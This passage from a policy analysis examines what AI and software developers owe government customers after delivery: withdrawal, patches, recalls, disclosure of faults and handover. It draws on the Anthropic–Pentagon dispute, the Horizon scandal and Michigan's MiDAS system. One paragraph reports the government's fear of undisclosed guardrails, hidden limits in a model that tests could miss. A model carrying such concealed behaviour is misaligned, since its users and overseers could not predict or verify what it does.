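Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. That reading excludes a contractor that openly enforces a restriction. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

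On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe different threats. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, and the second designation remains in force until a court rules otherwise. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

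### The best case for each side

The government's case is strongest without the kill switch argument. An army plans operations months ahead around the tools it expects to have, and Thayer argues that it can't be sure a tool will be available if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. No commander wants to make that call during an attack. The department also feared what Lawfare describes as undisclosed guardrails, limits that Anthropic might build into a model to reflect its own morality. Tests could miss such limits if they affected the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances.

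The government also argued that ending its own contract would still leave Claude inside other contractors' products. This is a fair point about how military software is built, although Michael didn't make it in his memo. Lin also noted that ordinary procurement rules have ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

Anthropic can answer that it acted as a good supplier should. It told its customer which uses it considered unsafe or wrong before the customer relied on the model for them. It had worked under the same two limits for about two years, and the department had praised the results. The government was free to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic was willing to help it switch. A company that meant to sabotage its customer would be unlikely to announce its objections first and negotiate over them for months.

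The government's argument justifies choosing another supplier. If "any lawful use" is essential to the military, it should not have to buy a model that doesn't allow it. But the argument doesn't justify labelling the company a security risk, because a buyer can plan around a disagreement that both sides know about. Hidden changes would be a better reason for the label, but the government told Lin's court that any supplier of such models could make them. Lin and Henderson have the stronger argument on the evidence in the California case, though the D.C. Circuit was applying a broader statute and owed the secretary considerable deference.

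### What the ruling means for patches and recalls

Fixing a model after handover changes its design, and recalling it stops it from working. Read literally, the majority's definition covers both actions, even when the developer has good intentions.

To fix the military translation model that confuses place names in one dialect, the developer could train a replacement that does not translate a name when its confidence is low. Most soldiers would welcome this, but the developer would also have manipulated the design so as to deny a function. If the department disliked the change, or was in an unrelated dispute with the developer, it could cite the replacement as evidence of a supply chain risk.

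In practice, the department has little reason to punish a supplier for repairs it wants. The majority was also ruling on a company that had refused a term the department considered essential, and a later court could limit the decision to such cases. But under the majority's reading, the developer has to rely mostly on the department's good sense for protection. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic says the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A developer aware of that risk may hesitate to give the department a warning it needs, that a model is unfit for a mission.

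The ruling is also confusing as guidance on how much control developers should keep over deployed systems. Anthropic lost even though it had no power over the deployed copy. OpenAI says it has more direct control over its classified deployment, so the same reading would apply to it at least as easily. The difference is that the department agreed to OpenAI's arrangement.

The best protection available is probably a contract under which the developer proposes patches and recalls and describes every intended change in behaviour, and the department tests and installs them. An approved patch would then be hard to describe as manipulation. Some risk would remain, since the department already tested and approved each version of Claude. Congress could do more by stating that a change or recall is not a supply chain risk if the supplier disclosed it and carried it out under its contract. Henderson's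 reading would produce much the same result without a new law.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Microsoft has withdrawn some services from a government customer, as the Defense Department feared Anthropic might do. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

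Microsoft hosted the service, so it could turn parts of it off, but it had not noticed the problem itself. In May it had announced that a review found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. In the second review, it examined its own business records rather than the customer's files. Those records supported parts of the journalists' account, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. A supplier can apparently learn enough to act without reading a customer's files, though in this case Microsoft needed reporters to tell it what to check.

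Microsoft was enforcing existing terms, while the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to accept new ones. Microsoft also cut off only particular services, not the customer's entire access, which reduced the disruption to work that nobody had complained about.

The withdrawal may not have protected anyone. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped taking part in something it considered wrong, which may be reason enough to withdraw. But one company's refusal won't end the surveillance if a government can switch suppliers in a week.

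### An order from the Commerce Department

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order came from the same government whose Defense Department had spent the spring arguing that Anthropic might cut off its technology without warning.

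A developer that is lawfully ordered to withdraw a system must do so, but it still owes its customers an immediate explanation, a way to retrieve their data and, if the order allows, access to an older model. The regulator bears most of the responsibility for the effects. An agency that relied on either model would have had to work without it for 19 days. In that time, the benefits agency with two spare examiners would have built up a backlog of more than 1,500 claims.

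There may be good reasons for such an order. If a model could help a foreign government build a weapon, preventing that matters more than avoiding a delay in sorting claims. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from certain people, and a regulator applying them may not consider domestic users at all. A test like the FDA's for hospital recalls would let the regulator stop new sales or foreign access while essential public services kept running.

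### Testing four possible rules

Notice periods work well when a developer is retiring a system, but badly in an emergency. If a hacker is changing people's queues, even a day is too long. Notice periods also fail when the customer's use of the system is itself the harm. If Microsoft had given the Israeli unit 90 days' notice, it would have hosted the recordings for another 90 days, or until the unit moved them.

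A fallback system helps whatever the reason for withdrawal. The benefits agency could train eight people to sort files by hand, keep them in other jobs, and turn the model off for one day each quarter to check that the arrangement works. The drills would take 32 working days of staff time a year. The developer should supply written instructions for running without the model, but the agency has to practise. A fallback is much harder to maintain for work that people never did by hand, such as searching millions of intercepted messages. The only realistic fallback there may be a second model from another developer.

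An independent decision-maker would settle whether a withdrawal is justified. Courts can do this, but they are slow. The department gave its staff 180 days from early March to remove Claude, and that deadline would have passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. An official or panel with security clearance could hold a hearing within ten days, as medical device law requires for an FDA order. The government will object that an outsider shouldn't decide which tools soldiers use in a war, so the review could cover only whether the developer may cut off access before the contract ends. That would leave military decisions to the government and still protect the customer from a sudden withdrawal.

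The strictest option would let a developer withdraw mid-contract only for a safety defect defined in the contract. For the claims model, this could mean a fault that is likely to cause serious injury and that no workaround can contain. Governments would gain the reliability Thayer wants, and developers could recall a system without being accused of sabotage. But developers would have a reason to describe moral objections as defects. Amodei's point about autonomous weapons shows how close the two can be, since he believed the model would make deadly mistakes. An independent party would still have to judge whether a developer's objection was a defect under the contract.

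This rule would also have forced Microsoft to keep serving the Israeli unit until its contract ended. That seems wrong if the customer had broken terms it accepted. A better version would add serious breaches of agreed limits to the list of reasons and let the developer cut off only the services involved.

The four rules are more useful together, with different terms for different reasons:

| Reason for withdrawal | Notice | Who decides | What the developer still owes |
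|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault that no workaround can confine | None | Developer or agency, with a hearing within ten days | A corrected model and help with the fallback |
| Business decision | Four months | Developer | Successor testing, data and support until the end |
| Customer breaks an agreed limit | Short, and only for the services involved | Independent panel, except in an emergency | Normal service for everything else |
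| Developer objects to a lawful use that the contract allows | Until the contract ends | Developer | An orderly move to another supplier |
| Regulator's order | As the order allows | Regulator, after weighing the harm to public services | Immediate explanation and any permitted substitute |

The obligation in the fourth row is the most demanding, because developers must keep supplying something they have come to think is wrong. It is fair only if they could see what they were agreeing to, so they have good reason to argue about "any lawful use" before signing. It also makes contract length important. A developer with doubts could insist on one-year terms, which would give it a regular chance to leave and the agency a date to plan for.

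## Who holds the duties, to whom, and for how long

A developer and an agency can agree in their contract when the developer may leave, but the people whose cases the system decides have no say. The developer also owes most continuing duties to the agency. Those duties protect the people affected only if the agency acts on what it learns and tells them about it, and Britain's Post Office did neither.

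### The Horizon scandal

In 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The supplier was ICL Pathway, which later became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had contracts with the Post Office but none with Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office held them responsible.

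The losses that Horizon showed were often not real. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that the system could show false losses. The Post Office maintained that the data was always accurate, although some of its staff knew or should have known that it wasn't. Until 2013, the Post Office used the data to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands more liable for losses.

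The most detailed account of what Fujitsu knew comes from a High Court lawsuit that about 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a searchable record of faults its support staff had come across. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Staff sometimes blamed user error even after the Post Office's own auditors had ruled it out. At times they debated whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters about a fault.

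Fujitsu could also change branch accounts remotely and make a new transaction look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. Its staff used one especially powerful access role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Use of the role was not logged before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when someone had logged on and off. In 2015 the Post Office said publicly that nobody could edit the transactions branches had recorded. Fujitsu's witnesses did not concede that remote changes were possible until shortly before the trial, after a former colleague, Richard Roll, described making them himself.

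In 2017 the Post Office told the High Court that Horizon's error log was irrelevant and contained nothing that affected branch accounts. It was repeating what Fujitsu had told it. The experts later found Horizon's bugs mainly through that log, and the Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 of the bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. Fujitsu produced another 5,000 log entries months after the trial ended.

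Defendants in the criminal cases had even less information. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a lawyer at the firm Cartwright King, advised that defendants should be told about bugs where the legal test for disclosure was met. According to the Post Office's *Updated disclosure note in relation to the context for "The Clarke Advice"*, the later review of past cases went back only to January 2010 because the known bugs were thought to affect only the newer version of Horizon. Fujitsu's records from 2006 would have shown that this belief was wrong.

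In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard the appeals of 42 people convicted after prosecutions between 2003 and 2013. According to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), the court quashed 39 of the convictions, partly because a fair trial had been impossible.

Lloyd (2026) reported in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026 redress had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled. Fujitsu (2025) has apologised and said it was discussing a contribution with the government. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that Lee Castleton, a former subpostmaster, is suing both Fujitsu and the Post Office. The Post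 Office Horizon IT Inquiry has yet to publish the remaining volumes of its report, including its full findings on Fujitsu's share of the blame.

### What a direct duty would have changed

If Fujitsu had owed a duty directly to anyone the Post Office accused based on Horizon's data, that person could have asked Fujitsu for the full record of what happened in the branch, a list of known faults that could have produced the alleged shortfall, and details of any remote changes.

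Fujitsu kept the full record, down to individual keystrokes, in a secure store, but the Post Office didn't consult it before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and Fraser cites Post Office documents suggesting that this sometimes put people off asking. In October 2012, the Post Office's ordinary management data indicated that a subpostmaster in Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the money but denied reversing the payment, and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the full record and found that the subpostmaster hadn't reversed it.

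The Post Office prosecuted about 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers. At an assumed £500 per person, full records for all of them would have cost £368,000. That is tiny compared with the cost of the redress, although the redress also covers people the Post Office never prosecuted. The records wouldn't have cleared everyone, and many subpostmasters would have needed an expert to read them.

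If Fujitsu had owed a duty directly to the accused, it might still have given them the same wrong answers that it gave the Post Office. But it would have broken that duty by doing so, and a judge could have ordered it to hand over the log. The Post Office also could not have decided alone what defendants saw.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2011 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing software called MiDAS with private contractors. The agency wanted it to decide as much of each claim as possible. If a claimant didn't return a questionnaire, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the system found fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made automatically and concluded that about 93% were wrong.

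Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued agency officials and contractors for violating their right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond before the state takes someone's money. Two of the contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, "played key roles" in developing and introducing MiDAS, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The first attempts to dismiss the due process claims failed. In 2019 an appeals court rebuked officials for blaming a program they were "implementing, overseeing and continuing", according to the Sugar Law Center's *Seeking Accountability For Victims of Unemployment Insurance Fraud Scheme* (2019), which takes the claimants' side.

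Four years later the same court sharply criticised the system again, but a divided panel held that the agency's leaders didn't have to face a jury, as Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*. Judging by the parties listed in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the contractors took part in that appeal only to oppose another person's attempt to join the case. Neither appeal was about what the contractors owed the people accused through MiDAS. Due process is also an awkward basis for suing a supplier, because the US Constitution generally binds private companies only when they act on the state's behalf.

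The two scandals call for different remedies. In Michigan, the state chose to treat an unanswered letter as fraud and to let software make that finding alone. Even perfectly built software would have accused people who missed the letter because they had moved. The contractors should have pointed this out, but the state could have worked it out for itself. The most useful duty would have been for the state to have someone check each case before imposing a penalty.

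In Britain, the Post Office depended on Fujitsu to tell it whether a bug in the Horizon accounting system had caused a shortfall, so a supplier's duty to disclose faults could have made a great difference. The Post Office was still responsible for deciding whom to prosecute and for choosing not to check the best evidence. In July 2016 its chief executive asked for a report on one critic's claims about Horizon, and colleagues called off the review the same day.

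A developer's duty to individuals should depend on what the agency does to them. Claimants placed in the wrong queue mainly need the agency to find and move their files. A public notice of the fault would also let them or their doctors ask about a delay. Someone accused of fraud needs evidence about their own case, and the agency shouldn't be able to block their request for it.

Answering such requests might take the developer little time, though it could reasonably fear receiving many of them. Suppose the benefits agency makes 200 fraud accusations a year using the model and half of those people ask for evidence. If each answer takes two hours because the developer already keeps a list of known faults, answering them all would take 200 hours a year. Claimants could also send their requests through the agency so that the developer wouldn't need to know who they are, provided that a judge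 or tribunal could order an answer if the agency or the developer refused.

### Should duties follow the data or the model?

Many government systems have more than one supplier, so someone has to decide which supplier owes what. A flow-down clause is a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its suppliers. The GSA's June draft required contractors to pass its AI terms to developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

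The GSA dropped those four roles from the final text, which covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Among those subcontractors, the terms flow down to companies that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The main contractor has to show compliance through flow-down terms, statements from its subcontractors and records of the checks it made.

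This produces an odd result for the claims software. If the integrator sends each medical file to a model on the developer's servers, the developer handles government data, and the terms should apply to it. If the integrator runs a licensed copy of the same model on its own servers, the developer never sees the data and probably owes nothing under the clause, even though it knows just as much about the model's faults.

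The companies that commented on the June draft disagreed about who should carry the duties. Will reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider to the rule's standards for models it doesn't control. Nvidia objected to placing the burden on publishers of open models that may never receive government data. It argued that these publishers couldn't meet the terms, so the rule would exclude their models from government work. Each company has a point about its own position, but if the GSA accepted both arguments for every duty, nobody would be responsible for a fault in an open model running on someone else's platform.

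Nvidia's principle that obligations should follow the data works well for confidentiality. Duties to disclose and correct faults should follow the model, since they depend on the developer's knowledge and ability to retrain it. An integrator can't promise that another company's model is free of faults, but because it chooses its suppliers, it can promise to buy only from developers that agree to report them.

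### A fault in one of three layers

Suppose a developer trains a language model, an integrator builds it into claims software, and the benefits agency then fine-tunes the model on its past decisions. The system starts misplacing claims from people with multiple sclerosis. The developer blames the agency's training files, the agency blames the model, and the integrator says it made neither the files nor the model.

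The agency can settle most of this by running the same 200 test files through three versions of the system. The table gives invented results for three possible causes.

| Version tested | Misplaced files if the original model is at fault | If the integrator's software is at fault | If the agency's fine-tuning is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 38 | 10 | 10 |
| Model inside the integrator's software | 40 | 39 | 12 |
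| Same system after fine-tuning | 41 | 40 | 40 |

In each column, the fault comes from the layer where the number of errors jumps. For example, the integrator's software might cut off long files after 50 pages, and people with relapsing illnesses tend to have long files. The agency can run this comparison only if it still has access to the original model, so the contract should require the integrator to keep an unmodified copy available.

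The developer and the agency divide the monitoring as they would without an integrator, and the integrator tests the whole product whenever it changes something. Whoever finds a serious fault should tell the other two at once. If the developer told only the integrator, and the integrator took five working days to tell the agency, the system would sort another 800 claims in the meantime.

The company or agency that made the faulty layer should correct it. Correcting the original model doesn't correct the agency's fine-tuned version. The agency has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result, so the developer should supply the settings and instructions needed. If the parties can't agree on the cause, the integrator should organise the investigation, because it signed the contract with the agency. Meanwhile, the agency should send the affected files to examiners, and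 the parties can settle who pays later.

### What an open-weight developer can do

Besides publishing warnings, the developer of an open-weight model can give each version a clear name, provide an address for fault reports, keep a public list of known faults and let users sign up for alerts. It should also say when it will stop maintaining a version. Even a small university laboratory could do most of this.

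The GSA's clause distinguishes an open-weight model from a fully open one, whose developer also publishes the training code and datasets. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, but Will notes that open-weight models get no such exception. The distinction also matters when investigating faults. An integrator can search a fully open model's training data and count the multiple sclerosis files in it. An integrator with only the weights can test the model but has to ask the developer what the model was trained on. A developer that keeps its training data private should therefore answer questions about it when someone reports a serious fault.

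An integrator that charges the agency for software built on a free model should do the work a paid developer would have done, which means following the public fault list and supplying corrections. The integrator chose the model, earns money from it and can retrain it, and it can include the cost of this work in its price. A developer that published the model for free and then sells the agency a hosted version should owe what any other paid supplier owes.

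### When the duties end

A statute of repose bars lawsuits after a set period from a product's sale or delivery, even if the injury happens later. In the United States, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protects makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over accidents more than 18 years after delivery. A replacement part has its own 18-year period. Manufacturers lose the protection if they hid relevant safety information from the aviation regulator. The EU's new Product Liability Directive generally sets a limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, and a substantial modification to the product starts a new period.

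Such limits set an end date for companies' obligations, which partly answers Wil-Rich's complaint that endless duties punish firms for making durable machines. But faults in public systems can stay hidden for a long time. A ten-year limit starting when Horizon reached the branches would have expired before 2013, when Clarke gave his advice. The limits therefore need an exception for concealment, like the one for aircraft.

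Fixed support periods, like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, are easier to plan around because the agency knows when patches will stop. They suit patching, which costs money for every version the developer maintains, but not warnings, since a danger is just as serious after support ends.

A duty that lasts as long as the agency uses the system avoids that gap, but it lets the agency decide how long the developer remains responsible. A fair duty should shrink over time. After support ends, the developer wouldn't have to test or patch the old model, but it would still have to warn customers it knew were using the model about any serious danger it learned of. A developer with ten agency customers could do this by keeping an up-to-date contact list and sending an occasional letter.

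Records have to be kept after an agency stops using a system. The subpostmasters in the 2021 appeal were still challenging convictions from prosecutions that began as long ago as 2003. The table compares the rules for a system that an agency accepts in January 2027 and stops using in January 2036. In this example, the developer discovers a serious fault in March 2034, and someone the agency accused of fraud in 2034 asks for evidence in 2038.

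| Rule | Does the developer have reason to warn in 2034? | Must it still have the evidence in 2038? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year statute of repose | Yes, because people can sue until January 2037 | No |
| Five-year support period | No, support ended in January 2032 | No |
| Duty for as long as the agency uses the system | Yes | No |
| The same duty, plus records for as long as people can challenge decisions | Yes | Yes |

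Under the last rule, the developer would keep the model, its fault list and its record of changes. Storing a large model costs perhaps a few hundred dollars a year, though running it again to reproduce an old decision would cost more. Claimants' files can stay with the agency, so the developer doesn't need to keep anyone's medical history.

### When the developer is sold or fails

A buyer that acquires an entire company normally acquires its liabilities too, as 3M did with the earplugs Aearo had designed before 3M bought it. If the buyer takes only assets, such as the model and the customer list, American courts usually leave the old liabilities with the seller, which may by then be an empty shell. Exceptions include cases where the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities or is really the same business under a new name. Section 13 of the Restatement can also make a buyer liable for its own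 failure to warn if it services the old products or has a similar relationship with the customers, and a reasonable company in its position would have warned them.

Federal agencies have some bargaining power when a contractor wants to transfer a government contract, because the contractor generally can't do so without the government's consent. An agency can refuse consent until the buyer has accepted the continuing duties and received the fault list, the test results and the names of the engineers who understand the model.

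An agency has less to bargain over when the developer goes bankrupt. A bankrupt American company can abandon a burdensome contract, including its promises to maintain a model. The Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep using software it has licensed, and the customer can usually enforce an escrow agreement too, but nobody has to keep supplying patches.

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the model in case the developer fails. The deposit should include the weights, the software that runs the model, the model's standing instructions, the training methods, the fault list and the developer's tests. Every six months the third party should start the model from the deposit and check that it gives the expected answers to 100 standard questions, because an incomplete deposit may otherwise go unnoticed until the agency needs it.

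Developers have good reason to be wary of depositing their weights, since these may be their most valuable property and every extra copy is another target for thieves. The agreement could let the agency run and repair the model for its own work, but not sell it or use it for anything else. For a classified system, the government could hold the deposit itself. Agencies using open-weight models already have the weights, so they need only the rest of the deposited material.

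Insurance can pay injured people after a developer runs out of money. But many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and a bankrupt company stops paying premiums. The contract should require cover that continues for several years after the developer closes. Even then, insurers often refuse to pay for faults the company knew about and hid, and few policies would pay out anything near the cost of the Horizon redress. When ten agencies use one model, a single fault can produce ten sets of claims at once.

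A dedicated fund would be better for keeping the system safe while the agencies look for a replacement. Suppose two engineers and the computers they need cost $600,000 for a year. Ten agencies could raise that by each setting aside $12,000 a year for five years. The fund could hire the failed developer's engineers before they find other jobs.

A new supplier needs the old fault list, the test results and a few months of running both systems side by side. The old supplier has little reason to help if it is still making money. Post Office executives recorded in January 2017 that Fujitsu saw their contract as a "cash cow" and that the Post Office did "not hold the power" in negotiations. They thought that if Fujitsu wouldn't cooperate, they could only start building an alternative. By then branches had depended on Horizon for well over a decade, and they still use a version of it. An agency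 should therefore agree handover terms with its first supplier before signing the contract, while it can still choose someone else.
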